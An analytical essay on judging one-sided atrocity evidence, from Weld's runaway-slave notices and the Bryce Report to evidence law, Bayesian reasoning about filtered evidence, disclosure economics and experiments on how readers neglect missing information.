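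In February 1839 the *Advocate* printed a sequel, in which Jim described how his brother was sold to New Orleans by a speculator called Major Ross. He added that Ross lived in a little white house on the right-hand side of King Street as you come in from the country. Property records show that a James L. Ross bought a house on the west side of King Street in 1831, which matches the side Jim described. The deed shows that Jim knew Charleston and Ross's address, but it does not record the sale of his brother, so Ashton's view that getting such a detail right made the story unassailable seems too strong. Jim also wrote that his brother begged Ross not to ship him off and that Ross only walked about and laughed. This may well be true, but no deed or advertisement could show it.

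Jim's worst accusation is in a similar position. He said he had seen a man rolling another round a yard in a barrel with nails driven through it, while the man who had ordered it sat and laughed. Ashton says the torturer, whom Jim called Bellinger, was in all likelihood William Cotesworth Bellinger Jr., who lived where Jim said he did. So the man probably existed, and Jim told the truth about many things that can be looked up. Those are reasons to believe him about the barrel, though nobody has confirmed that story.

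Ashton is more tentative about what became of Jim. She thinks he was probably James Matthews, a labourer who died in Hallowell, Maine, in 1886. Matthews told census-takers that his parents came from South Carolina, and he lived in the town where abolitionists had published the *Advocate*. But he does not appear in Maine records until 1850, and his parents' origin and his town could fit another man much more easily than Fogle's notice could.

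Fogle's notice was eight months old when the *Advocate* began the story, so the main facts were checkable from the start. A reader in Charleston could have confirmed them in 1838, but people there had little reason to help abolitionists, and the editors in Maine may not have had a copy of the *Courier*. Fogle would have recognised Jim, his own runaway, at once even without the name. But by omitting it, the editors did conceal what Jim now called himself, and they did not disclose where he was working.

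William Wells Brown, another fugitive, invited the check himself by sending copies of his narrative to slaveholders he knew, including Enoch Price, from whom he had escaped. In January 1848 Price wrote back to one of Brown's friends, confirming that the author was his slave Sanford, who had run away on 1 January 1834, and Brown printed the letter. This was brave, since Price still claimed to own him.

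### The Bryce Report

Governments have also published atrocity evidence from witnesses they would not name. In December 1914 the British prime minister, H. H. Asquith, appointed a committee under James Bryce, a historian and former ambassador, to judge reports of German crimes in Belgium. *The Bryce Report* opens with the committee's terms of reference, which were to consider evidence "collected on behalf of His Majesty's Government". Britain was at war with Germany, and its government had both gathered the evidence and chosen the people who would judge it.

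Most of the evidence was some 1,200 statements, largely from Belgian refugees. Lawyers took the statements without putting the witnesses on oath, and the committee did not question the witnesses itself. It printed many of the statements in a long appendix but left out the names, because the Germans occupied Belgium and might have punished the witnesses' relatives. The committee promised that the originals would stay at the Home Office, where people could consult them after the war.

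The Bryce report came out on 12 May 1915, five days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*. History Ireland's *James Bryce and the politics of inhumanity* credits it with great influence on opinion abroad, especially in the United States. Newspapers had already been full of stories about babies on bayonets and boys whose hands German soldiers had cut off. *The Historian Who Sold Out*, a hostile essay on Bryce from History News Network, lists some of them. The committee left out many of the wildest accounts, according to the Willa Cather Foundation's *The Bryce Committee*. But it kept some tales of rape and mutilation for which no other evidence has turned up.

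The historian Trevor Wilson has suggested a reason, which the encyclopedia article *Committee on Alleged German Outrages* summarises. In his view, the members feared that rejecting the sensational charges would make the public also doubt the more ordinary crimes that the German army really had committed. After the war the original statements disappeared, and critics took the loss as a sign of bad faith. By the 1930s many British and American readers considered the whole report propaganda.

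For *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), John Horne and Alan Kramer examined German soldiers' diaries and military records as well as Belgian and French sources. They confirmed that German troops deliberately killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in the first months of the war, burned towns and used civilians as human shields. They found no support for the stories of children with severed hands. They also rejected the German government's defence that its troops were responding to organised attacks by armed civilians. Many German soldiers sincerely believed in these attacks, but Horne and Kramer concluded that the belief was a collective delusion.

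The committee had mixed claims that varied widely in how easily they could be checked. At Louvain, where German troops killed 248 people and destroyed about an eighth of the houses, neutral visitors could see the ruins, and investigators could identify the dead by name and question their neighbours. An anonymous refugee's account of a mutilation in an unidentified village contained almost nothing an investigator could verify. If the committee had printed the two kinds of claim separately, accounts like the refugee's could have been discredited without casting so much doubt on the evidence from places like Louvain.

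Historians have argued that the damage lasted into the next war. Deborah Lipstadt's *Beyond Belief* (1986) describes American journalists who remembered the false stories of 1914–18 and discounted reports of the murder of Europe's Jews. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, objected to mentioning gas chambers in an Allied declaration on Poland. The reports reminded him of a story from the previous war that the Germans boiled down corpses for fat, a lie which, he wrote, had led people to dismiss true stories as well. He cited the corpse story, not Bryce's report, so it is hard to tell how much of the later disbelief the report caused. Many people would probably have found the death camps hard to believe anyway.

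## Evidence taken from the opponent's own records

Horne and Kramer could settle much of the argument about Belgium because they read German soldiers' diaries as well as Belgian sources. Weld had tried something similar in 1839, filling most of his book with slaveholders' own words. People are unlikely to invent statements that damage themselves, which are known as admissions against interest. Weld called a voluntary confession "the best evidence possible" because a man who confesses freely does so despite every motive he has to hide the truth. He wrote that courts give no weight to an accused man's denial.

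His argument runs as follows:

1. Slaveholders wrote the statements in the book.
2. The statements disgrace the people who wrote them.
3. People do not invent falsehoods that disgrace themselves.
4. So the statements are probably true.

For the runaway advertisements, at least, the conclusion holds up better than the premises do.

### Whose statements they were

The first premise is only partly true. Weld introduced his extracts about collars and chains as the testimony of slaveholders, but eight of the 28 came from sheriffs, jailers and a police captain, describing prisoners who belonged to other people. J. H. Hand, a jailer in Louisiana, wrote that a man named John had scars on his wrists "occasioned, as he says, by handcuffs". This was not an admission by Hand. His notice is good evidence of the scars because he had little reason to invent them, but he relied on John's account for their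 cause.

Owners did not always admit to causing the injuries they described. Micajah Ricks of Nash County, North Carolina, did so in July 1838, when he advertised for a woman who had run away with two children and wrote of her face, "I burnt her with a hot iron". But R. Furman of Charleston wrote only that Dick, aged about 19, had lost the small toe of one foot. Thomas Crutchfield of Tennessee wrote that Cy's fingers were burnt off when he was young, perhaps before Crutchfield owned him. Weld said that the advertisers were describing "the work of their own hands", which was true of Ricks but unproven for most of the others. He conceded that some of the injuries were probably accidents, though he thought it "totally improbable" that many were.

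Outside the advertisements, slaveholders were often describing other slaveholders. Weld reported that a traveller in Maryland and Virginia would hear of horrible cruelties in the Carolinas and Georgia, and on reaching those states would hear the same about Florida and Louisiana. In 1835 the editor of the *Maryville Intelligencer*, in East Tennessee, wrote that slaves on their way to Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana faced a condition second only to that of the wretches in hell. He risked nothing by condemning planters hundreds of miles away, and doing so may have made his neighbours look kind. He could also have been repeating rumour. Summers, the Virginia legislator whom Weld quoted on the golden rule, was speaking in a debate about whether to end slavery in the state, so he had a political reason to describe slaveholders harshly.

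In about 1836 Lewis Tappan, a New York abolitionist, received a letter from Montgomery, Alabama, signed Thomas Oglethorpe. It contained a human ear, which the writer called "a specimen of a negro's ears" and offered for Tappan's "collection". Weld saw the letter. Somebody had certainly cut off an ear, but the letter did not establish whose it was, whether the person was alive at the time, or even the sender's real name. The sender was trying to horrify an enemy and may well have exaggerated, so the usual reason for trusting an admission does not apply to him. The contents list in the American Anti-Slavery Society's *The Anti-Slavery Examiner, Part 3 of 4* calls the sender Aylethorpe and states as fact that he cut off a slave's ear.

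### Shame and the need for accuracy

Weld's account of cruelty undermines his second premise. He argued that the state of mind that makes a man cruel also blinds him to his cruelty: "To him, they do not seem to be cruelties." If that is right, many advertisers saw nothing disgraceful in what they wrote, so shame could not have stopped them from lying.

Slaveholders did grow warier once Northerners began to quote them. Weld complained that slaveholders in the upper South, who had once talked freely about cruelty further south, often answered questions with denials after the antislavery societies started work. So the stories could embarrass them in front of New Yorkers. But Ricks was advertising in Raleigh, to people in North Carolina.

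A much better reason to believe the advertisements is that owners needed strangers to recognise their runaways. T. J. De Yampert, a merchant in Mobile, advertised for a boy of about twelve who wore a chain dog-collar engraved with De Yampert's name. If the boy had worn no collar, the notice would have sent people looking for the wrong child. Ricks added that he had "tried to make the letter M", presumably because the brand was hard to read and a searcher expecting a neat letter might have let the woman pass. The rewards in Weld's extracts run from $10 to $250, so these men were willing to pay for the right person.

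A numerical example shows how the two reasons differ. The weight of a statement depends on how much likelier its author was to make it if it was true than if it was false. Suppose, for illustration, that half the owners whose runaways wore collars mentioned them, and that one in a thousand owners whose runaways did not wear collars falsely mentioned one. A notice that mentions a collar then multiplies the odds that there was one by 500 (0.5 divided by 0.001). Shame discourages owners from inventing collars, but also from mentioning real ones. If it reduces both figures by the same proportion, say to a tenth, the ratio is still 500. Shame strengthens the evidence only when it deters false statements more than true ones. The wish to recover a runaway strengthens the evidence directly, because it gives owners a reason to mention real collars and a reason not to invent them.

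An owner had reason to be accurate only about details that would help a stranger identify the runaway. A stranger could not see that a man had lost a molar, so an owner had no reason to mention it. This weakens Weld's inference that masters had knocked or pulled out people's front teeth, which he based on advertisers mentioning missing front teeth and never any others. His observation that the people with missing teeth were all young, where the owner gave an age, is better evidence, though it does not rule out accidents or fights.

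An owner could also lie about the cause of a scar without making the person any harder to find, or he could be wrong about it. The drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as factors to consider in judging a witness. An honest owner can fail at any of these, and one who had bought someone already scarred might know only what the seller told him.

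### What open publication shows

Ambrose Sevier, a United States senator from Arkansas, advertised for a man named Bob whose back was "much scarred with the whip". H. Hitchcock, a supreme court judge in Mobile, advertised for Ellis, who had lost an ear. Both men had reputations to protect, yet they published these descriptions in newspapers under their own names, evidently expecting no censure from readers. Their notices are therefore evidence about their neighbours' attitudes to such injuries, as well as about Bob and Ellis.

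This is hard to reconcile with Weld's main argument. If the notices disgraced owners among their neighbors, publishing them does not show that the community tolerated such things. But if the community did tolerate them, shame is no reason to believe the notices. The second description seems to fit most of the advertisements better, and accepting it does little to weaken Weld's argument, since owners had to be accurate either way.

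White Southerners sometimes objected loudly to cruelty. In April 1834 a crowd in New Orleans wrecked the house of Delphine Lalaurie after a fire exposed the slaves she had chained and tortured there. Three years later owners were advertising in the New Orleans *Bee* for runaways in iron collars, and Weld could collect such notices month after month. Some readers may have disapproved of the collars and kept quiet, but the city apparently tolerated them.

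Harriet Beecher Stowe later argued in the same way from court records. In *Does Public Opinion Protect the Slave?*, a chapter of her *Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, she discussed the case of Souther, a Virginian who had tortured a slave to death. His lawyers debated whether he had committed any crime, and the lower court convicted him of second-degree murder and sentenced him to five years. Stowe asked "what sort of public sentiment" this showed. In 1851 the higher court's judges repeated that a master could not be prosecuted for beating his slave, however cruelly, if the slave survived, but they also said that Souther deserved a conviction for first-degree murder. Quoting either passage alone would mislead readers about what Virginia's judges would tolerate.

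### How courts treat such statements

American courts have rules for evidence of this kind, and their reasons differ from Weld's. Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts.

Under Rule 801(d)(2), however, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side uses it against him, whether or not he is ashamed of it. In 2011 the drafters stopped calling such statements "admissions" because a statement can qualify "even if it 'admitted' nothing", according to their note, reprinted in *Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*. The rule also covers statements by people who spoke for the party, such as his agents, but not by people who merely resemble him. Ricks's notice could therefore be used against Ricks but not against a planter in Georgia. Weld accused slaveholders as a group, and so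 treated one man's words as evidence against the rest.

Rule 804(b)(3), on statements against interest, is closer to what Weld had in mind. It applies when the speaker cannot testify, for instance because he has died. *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints the test, which is whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if he believed it was true. The reason must be that the statement seriously threatened his property or money, or exposed him to serious legal liability. Disgrace does not count under this rule. It does under California's version, but only as "social disgrace in the community", and Ricks's community seems to have been untroubled. His notice also served his financial interest, since he was trying to recover three people whom the law treated as his property. So even this rule would probably exclude one of Weld's most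 damaging extracts, though the extract is very likely true.

When such a statement exposes its speaker to criminal liability and a party offers it in a criminal case, the rule also requires corroboration. Under an amendment that took effect in December 2024, judges must consider the circumstances in which the speaker made the statement and any evidence that supports or undermines it. In their note, which Capra and colleagues also reprint, the drafters mention timing, spontaneity and the speaker's likely motives. These factors are also worth checking when the evidence is a newspaper notice.

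The third rule deals with quotation. Under Rule 106, the rule of completeness, a party who introduces part of a statement has to accept any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (current wording, from Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*). The drafters' example is a murder defendant who says he owned the weapon and, in the same statement, that he sold it months before the killing. If the prosecutor quotes only the first half, the jury will think the defendant admitted owning the weapon at the time of the crime. The defendant may then introduce the second half, and since 2023 the prosecutor cannot keep it out with a hearsay objection.

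The rule covers the rest of a statement only if it corrects a false impression. According to Capra and colleagues' reprinted note, a defendant who first denies his guilt and later admits it cannot insist that the denial be introduced as evidence merely because it contradicts the confession.

### Finding the original and reading around it

When a campaigner's book quotes an opponent's records, an AI reading it should find the original document, confirm that the quoted words are there, and read what surrounds them. In a trial, the opposing lawyer would ask for the rest of the document, but no one does that for an AI reading a book.

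The original of a quoted passage can be hard to find. Weld quoted a passage from James Paulding's *Letters from the South* (1817) in which three women and three chained men follow a cart of half-naked children along a road, and a white man with pistols in his belt rides behind them. Paulding cut the passage from the 1835 reprint, and by 1839 he was Secretary of the Navy. A program that searched only the reprint would report that Weld had made it up. Dates can also be wrong. An online transcription of Weld's book dates one Memphis notice to 1338, and one from a Natchez jailer to 1828, although the jailer's other notices are from 1838. A checker should allow for likely misprints before reporting an extract as missing.

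Weld quotes an 1814 letter in which Jefferson says that few people doubted that slaves were legitimate property. The quotation shows why the other steps matter. In the middle of the original sentence, Jefferson also says that men brought up among degraded slaves did not reflect that they and their fathers had largely caused the degradation. Weld's version leaves out this clause without marking the omission. The clause would have helped Weld's argument, so he was probably copying a text that someone else had already shortened.

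The previous sentence of the letter weakens Weld's case, because in it Jefferson says he is describing the generation already mature when he entered public life, before the Revolutionary War. He had hoped that younger men would be better, and was not sure that they were. The letter is therefore good evidence of what one well-placed Virginian thought of the planters of about 1770, but weaker evidence about slaveholders in 1839. Jefferson's phrase "have yet doubted" does suggest, however, that he had seen little change by 1814.

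A checker can also use Rule 106 to judge how much of the surrounding text to report. If Hitchcock's notice also said that Ellis had lost his ear under an earlier owner, anyone quoting it against Hitchcock ought to include that, but they could leave out a remark that Ellis was a good carpenter. The checker should then accept only what the document supports, which here is that Hitchcock advertised for a man with one ear missing.

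### Wells, Fitzhugh and Marx

Later campaigners worked in the same way. Benjamin Lundy printed abuses of slavery under the title "The Black List" in the early 1820s, and *Behold the Wicked Abominations That They Do* treats that column as a forerunner of *A Red Record* (1895), the Black journalist Ida B. Wells's work on lynching, the killing of accused people by mobs. Wells wrote that "out of their own mouths shall the murderers be condemned." She took her cases from the yearly lists in the *Chicago Tribune*, a white newspaper, so that nobody could accuse her of exaggerating.

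Defenders of lynching said that it punished the rape of white women. Wells printed figures for 1892 showing that mobs killed 241 people, 160 of them Black. Of those 160, 46 were accused of rape and another 11 of attempted rape. Even if every accusation was true, the defence did not account for most of the killings of Black people in its own side's figures.

Wells accepted the newspapers' reports that mobs had killed people, but she did not accept all the causes they gave, which she called "alleged". She had good reason to treat the two differently, because white Southerners who reported a lynching gained nothing by inventing the death, whereas the accusation excused the mob. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), when it held that the rule on statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker.

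Her book also includes a telegram from July 1893, in which a man at the Memphis *Public Ledger* told a Chicago newspaper that whites would take a prisoner named Lee Walker from jail and burn him that night, and asked whether it could send Miss Wells to write it up. The mob did kill Walker. The telegram is strong evidence that people in Memphis knew of the plan in advance, and that at least one of them felt safe joking about it to a newspaper.

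George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, used his opponents' records to defend slavery. In *Cannibals All!* (1857) he argued that employers in free societies took more from their workers than masters took from slaves, and owed them nothing when they were old or sick. He drew on British reports about labour in factories and mines, and named one chapter "The National Era an Excellent Witness", after an antislavery newspaper in Washington. Much of the British evidence was sound. In 1842, for example, a royal commission found that women and small children in harness were dragging coal carts underground. A reader could confirm this in the commission's report without trusting Fitzhugh.

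Karl Marx used the same kind of source to attack capitalism. In *Capital* (1867) he quoted an official inquiry's report on William Wood, a nine-year-old in the potteries who had started work before he was eight and worked from six in the morning until about nine at night. Marx and Fitzhugh wanted opposite things, but the report is equally good evidence of Wood's working conditions whichever of them cites it.

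Officials wrote such reports, and some of them wanted new laws, so the reports were not quite confessions by the factory owners. In 1832 Michael Sadler, a member of Parliament campaigning for a ten-hour day, chaired a committee on child labour that published the workers' evidence before the employers had given theirs. An advocate who quotes "the other side's own records" may be quoting that side's internal critics, as Weld did with Summers.

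Marx was careless with at least one quotation. In 1864 he quoted William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, as saying that an "intoxicating augmentation of wealth and power" was entirely confined to the propertied classes. In 1872 the economist Lujo Brentano accused Marx of inventing the sentence, which does not appear in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. *The Times* had reported both halves of it the morning after the speech, but in separate sentences. In one, Gladstone said that he would view the increase with pain if he believed that only the well-off had shared in it. In the other, he explained that his figures came from income-tax returns, which did not cover labourers. Neither Marx, who joined the two remarks, nor Brentano, who checked one record, gave readers a fair idea of the speech.

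Marx saw a problem with official reports that Fitzhugh ignored. In the preface to *Capital*, he warned German readers against feeling superior to England. He wrote that conditions in their own country would appal them if its governments appointed commissions as powerful and inspectors as impartial as England's. Britain looked bad partly because its government had investigated conditions there. No Southern state sent inspectors to plantations to question slaves and publish their answers. When Fitzhugh wrote that the slaves of the South were the happiest people in the world, he had no official record of what they said to compare with William Wood's evidence.

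## What a true but selected fact is worth

Much of Fitzhugh's British evidence would have passed a careful check, but he went to official reports looking for misery, just as Weld went to Southern newspapers looking for cruelty. A reader who has confirmed the facts still has to decide how far they should change his mind, and that depends heavily on how the advocate found them.

### Five verified cases

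Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds. For two rival hypotheses, A and B:

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × P(evidence | A) ÷ P(evidence | B)

Here P(evidence | A) is the probability of getting the evidence if A is true. The likelihood ratio is one of the two probabilities divided by the other. If the ratio is 1, the evidence gives the reader no reason to change how likely he thinks A is.

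The rule gives the right answer only if "evidence" covers everything relevant the reader has learned. Someone who reads Weld's book learns that a man wore an iron collar, and also that Weld, who was looking for such cases, chose to print this one. So the evidence to weigh is that the advocate presented this case, not just that the case is true.

Suppose a campaigner cites abuse on five named estates and a checker confirms all five cases. Hypothesis A is that abuse occurs on 30 per cent of estates, and hypothesis B is that it occurs on 5 per cent. If the five estates were the entire random sample, each case would be six times as likely under A as under B, and all five together would be 6⁵, or 7,776, times as likely.

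Suppose the campaigner searched 100 estates and would have presented five cases whenever he found at least five. He was practically certain to find them under A and had a 56 per cent chance under B, so the ratio is only about 1.8. A reader who gave A a 50 per cent chance should raise it to 64. If he had searched only ten estates under the same rule, finding five cases would have been very unlikely under B, and the ratio would be about 2,400.

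| How the campaigner got his five cases | Probability under A (30%) | Probability under B (5%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took five estates at random and found abuse on all of them | 0.0024 | 0.0000003 | 7,776 |
| Searched 10, shows five if there are five | 0.15 | 0.00006 | about 2,400 |
| Searched 30, shows five if there are five | 0.97 | 0.016 | about 62 |
| Searched 100, shows five if there are five | almost 1 | 0.56 | about 1.8 |
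| Searched 100, shows every case he finds | 0.0000000004 | 0.18 | about 1 to 500 million |

In the last row, the five cases are overwhelming evidence that abuse is rare, because a campaigner who prints everything he finds would have printed about thirty under A. A checker would reach the same verdicts on the five estates in every row, so the size of the search and the rule for reporting what it found matter as much as whether the cases are true.

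In this calculation, verification removes the chance of fabrication. Suppose that before the check there was a one in ten chance that the campaigner would have invented cases to reach five if he had found fewer real ones. With ten estates searched, the ratio before the check is only about 2.4, and the check raises it a thousandfold. With 100 estates searched, the check raises it only from about 1.6 to 1.8, because the campaigner could probably have found five true cases even if abuse was rare.

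Readers rarely know how many estates a campaigner searched. Suppose a reader thinks ten and 100 equally likely. The reader has to average the probability of getting five cases across the two search sizes under each hypothesis, then divide one average by the other, which gives a ratio of about 2. Averaging the two ratios, 2,400 and 1.8, wrongly gives about 1,200. Under B, nearly all the probability of getting five cases comes from the larger search, so a serious possibility of a large search makes the five cases much weaker evidence.

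The strength of filtered evidence also depends on the rival hypothesis. If a defender of the estates had claimed that abuse occurred on only one in a thousand, five verified cases from a search of 100 would count against that claim by about 14 million to one. Filtered evidence can be very strong against a flat denial but nearly useless for choosing between two moderate estimates. Sarah Grimké kept hearing that slaves were well treated, which was close to a flat denial.

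All this assumes that the campaigner recognises every abuse he comes across and that the estates are independent of one another, which neighbouring plantations under one overseer would not be. An AI could easily redo the arithmetic under other assumptions. Besides his cases, the campaigner would need to tell it how many places he looked and what he would have done if he had found fewer abuses.

### The clever arguer

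Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, made the general point with an imaginary salesman. Two boxes are for sale, and one contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" works for whichever owner pays him more. He may say only true things, but he doesn't have to say everything he knows. He points out that his client's box has a blue stamp, which is known to be more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones.

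Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, asks whether the arguer's remarks must raise the buyer's estimate. It seems they must, since each is true and relevant, but then an arguer with enough signs to choose from could convince the buyer of anything.

He answers that the buyer should condition on the procedure that led the arguer to speak. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that comes up heads two-thirds of the time or one that does so a third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the flipper had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they were, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. If he had resolved to mention those three flips only if all ten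 together made him more than 98 per cent sure that the coin favours heads, at least eight were heads, and the odds are at least 64 to 1 that it does.

The same thing happens when the listener can see the fact for himself. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to the remaining door, which wins two times in three. If the host would have opened that door whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses. The contestant can see that the room is empty, but he can't tell whether to switch unless he knows the host's rule.

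In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a buyer's confidence should start at 50 per cent and rise with each point in the sales talk, then fall sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the buyer now knows that no more points are coming. This reasoning works when the arguer has run out of points, but an author may stop for lack of space. If Weld really printed only a tiny fraction of the atrocities he found, readers could infer little from the end of his book about how many more there were. A visitor to Nassau Street could have checked whether he had by counting the notices he left out.

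A weak case can even help the other side, since an advocate who had something better would presumably have used it. People sometimes reason this way. In four experiments on hearing both sides of a dispute, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a case that weakly supported one side when judged alone often made listeners more confident in the other side.

Yudkowsky also warned against dismissing an argument merely because somebody selected it. A person annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the subject and has already heard his own side's best points. He has no reason to think the opponent is hiding good points for his side that he hasn't heard, so he should give the opponent's facts close to full weight. A newcomer who hears only one side should be much more careful. The advice seems right, but it relies on people knowing which of the two they are, and a partisan may overestimate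 how well he knows his own side's evidence.

### What silence reveals

So far the buyer has had to guess at the arguer's procedure. Economists have studied advocates who expect their audience to make such guesses. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper on warranties published the same year, considered sellers who can withhold information about a product but cannot lie about it. Surprisingly, they found that under certain conditions buyers learn nearly everything the sellers know.

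To see why, suppose that several planters each keep an accurate punishment book. The books record one, two, three, four or five floggings a month, and each number is equally common. Every planter wants the public to think his number is low, and he can open his book or keep it shut. If all the books stayed shut, the public would guess the average, three, so planters with one or two would do better to open theirs. The public would then realise that the shut books record three, four or five floggings, and would guess four. Planters with three would then open their books, which would raise the guess for the rest to four and a half, so planters with four would open theirs too. Only planters with five would keep their books shut, and the public would know their number anyway.

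Economists call this unravelling. It requires that opening a book costs nothing, that nobody can falsify one, and that the public knows each planter has one. The public must also know which way the planters want to push its opinion, and must assume the worst when a planter keeps the book closed. The planters must expect the public to assume this.

The requirement that probably fails most often is that the public knows the information exists. Suppose half the planters keep no book, for reasons unrelated to how often they flog anyone. Planters with four or five floggings can now pass for planters without records. In the end, those with one, two or three open their books, and the public guesses about 3.4 for everybody else. That guess is too low for the planters who are hiding their books and too high for most of those who have none.

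Readers of Weld's claim that masters "often" used iron collars were in roughly this position. If they had known he had a reliable count, his failure to print it would have suggested that the number was disappointingly low. They had no reason to think he had one, so they could infer very little from its absence.

Opposing advocates may do better than a single one. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the common belief that competition between advocates brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who is neither sophisticated nor well informed, and that one who is both may not need it, because he can rely on unravelling.

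Gentzkow and Kamenica give a condition under which competing advocates can lead a committee to the truth: whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. Suppose abuse occurs on 20 per cent of estates. If the committee thinks the figure is 10, the campaigner gains by correcting it, and if the committee thinks it is 30, the planters do. As long as both sides know the truth and can prove it, the side hurt by a mistake will speak up, so even a quite naive committee can end up at 20.

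But often only one side knows what has been left out. Clarkson could spot Mr Norris's silence about kidnapping because Norris had talked to him freely about it earlier. On a plantation, the owner kept whatever records there were, and the slaves, who knew most about the floggings, had few ways to publish anything. If a committee's estimate of the floggings was too low, the slaves could seldom prove it, and the owner, who could, had no wish to.

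Competition can also fail because a question has more than two sides. Yudkowsky thought two clever arguers were almost as good as one curious inquirer in the case of the two boxes, but doubted that this holds for problems with many sides. The British campaign was arguably such a problem. Clarkson's committee and the Liverpool merchants disputed whether to end the trade, and neither had much reason to present evidence about freeing the slaves already in the West Indies.

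### When the best cases inform more than random ones

A selected sample can be worth more to the person judging it than a random sample of the same size. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found this in *Strategic Sample Selection* when they compared the highest results from a larger batch with the same number of random results.

One of their examples is an examiner who lets a student choose which question to answer. Suppose that the student's mark on any question is his ability plus some luck, and that he picks the best of ten. His mark will overstate his ability, but the examiner knows he chose from ten questions and can subtract the expected excess. The remaining error comes from how much the luck on the best question varies between students. If luck is normally distributed, the standard deviation of the best of ten draws is only about 0.59 times that of a single draw, so the examiner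 learns more about ability from the chosen question than he would from a random one.

He learns less if the luck follows an exponential distribution, in which very large values are more common and the best of ten varies about 1.24 times as much as a single draw. The Gumbel distribution is in between. Picking the best moves every result up by the same amount and changes nothing else, so selection neither helps nor hurts. Di Tillio and colleagues gave the exact condition for a single observation in a 2018 draft, using F(x), the probability that the luck is no greater than x. Searching a bigger batch makes the result more accurate if −log F is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards), and less accurate if −log F is log-convex. Roughly, log-concavity here means that the distribution produces extreme high values no more often than the Gumbel does.

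The examiner has to know how many questions the student chose from. If he allows for a choice of ten and the student had 100, he will overrate the student by almost one standard deviation of luck. The 2018 draft confirms that uncertainty about this number usually hurts the examiner, although a selected result can still be better for him than a random one. Selection can even help an examiner who doesn't know about it, if he was strongly inclined to fail the student, because the inflated marks then lead him to pass more good students he would otherwise have failed than bad ones.

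This is little help to someone reading about the five estates. Abuse either occurred there or it didn't, so the selected cases have no maximum value from which to learn. The theorem might apply to a quantity such as the number of lashes. If a campaigner reported the most severe flogging from each of several districts, and readers knew how many floggings he had chosen from, they could learn a good deal about ordinary severity. But a few masters were probably far crueller than the rest, and with that kind of distribution, picking the extremes makes the reports less informative.

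### How people handle one-sided evidence

The theory depends on readers noticing what is missing and working out why, which is a lot to expect. Several experiments have tested whether they do.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of legal disputes. In one, a union official was suing a drugstore that had him arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, and others read both sides. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff.

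The experimenters made it as easy as they could for students to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly told those who read only one side that the jurors had seen more. They chose at random which side a student read, and the arguments added no facts to the background, so a student could have guessed most of what the other side would argue. Even so, in the first experiment, with 137 students and six cases, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for him, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's and 11.3 among those who read both.

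The one-sided readers were also more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident contained the true number, and the ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for one-sided readers and 11.1 for the others. Yet the one-sided readers' predictions were no more accurate, and those of students who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The difference in confidence is small, but people who know they are missing half the arguments ought to give wider ranges, not narrower ones. Arguments from a single side form a coherent story, and coherence seems to make people confident.

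When actors delivered longer arguments on video to 203 students, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9. To try to reduce the gap, a final experiment had half of its 149 students rate, before predicting, whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap was 2.7 votes among these students and 7.1 among the rest. On average, the students who gave ratings expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker, so they apparently already had a sensible opinion of it but had not thought to use it.

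Legal arguments leave some doubt about the right answer. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that doubt by using numbers. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants in Bonn earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as the guess. It held back the others, except when it needed some of them to make up a minimum of three. Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

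In one task, a participant saw 150 first and then 110, 150 and 110. The average of those four is 130. But two numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70. Including those guesses brings the average down to 110, which happened to be right. The 74 participants who faced this problem guessed 119 on average. A comparison group of 38, whose screens also displayed a 70 for each missing number, guessed 110.

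Enke measured the error on a scale from 0, for correctly allowing for the missing numbers, to 1, for averaging only the visible ones. Across all the tasks, the average error was 0.4 to 0.6. That average is misleading because few people made a partial allowance. Only about half of the participants followed any consistent method, and 87 per cent of those either allowed for the missing numbers exactly or ignored them completely.

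Further tests suggest that most of the people who ignored the missing numbers did so because they hadn't thought of them, not because the correction was too hard. An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the error, even when every missing number was certain to be 70. This is worrying for readers of Weld, because his hundreds of vivid extracts could also keep them from thinking about what is missing. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in a game where people made investment decisions after seeing how other people's investments had turned out.

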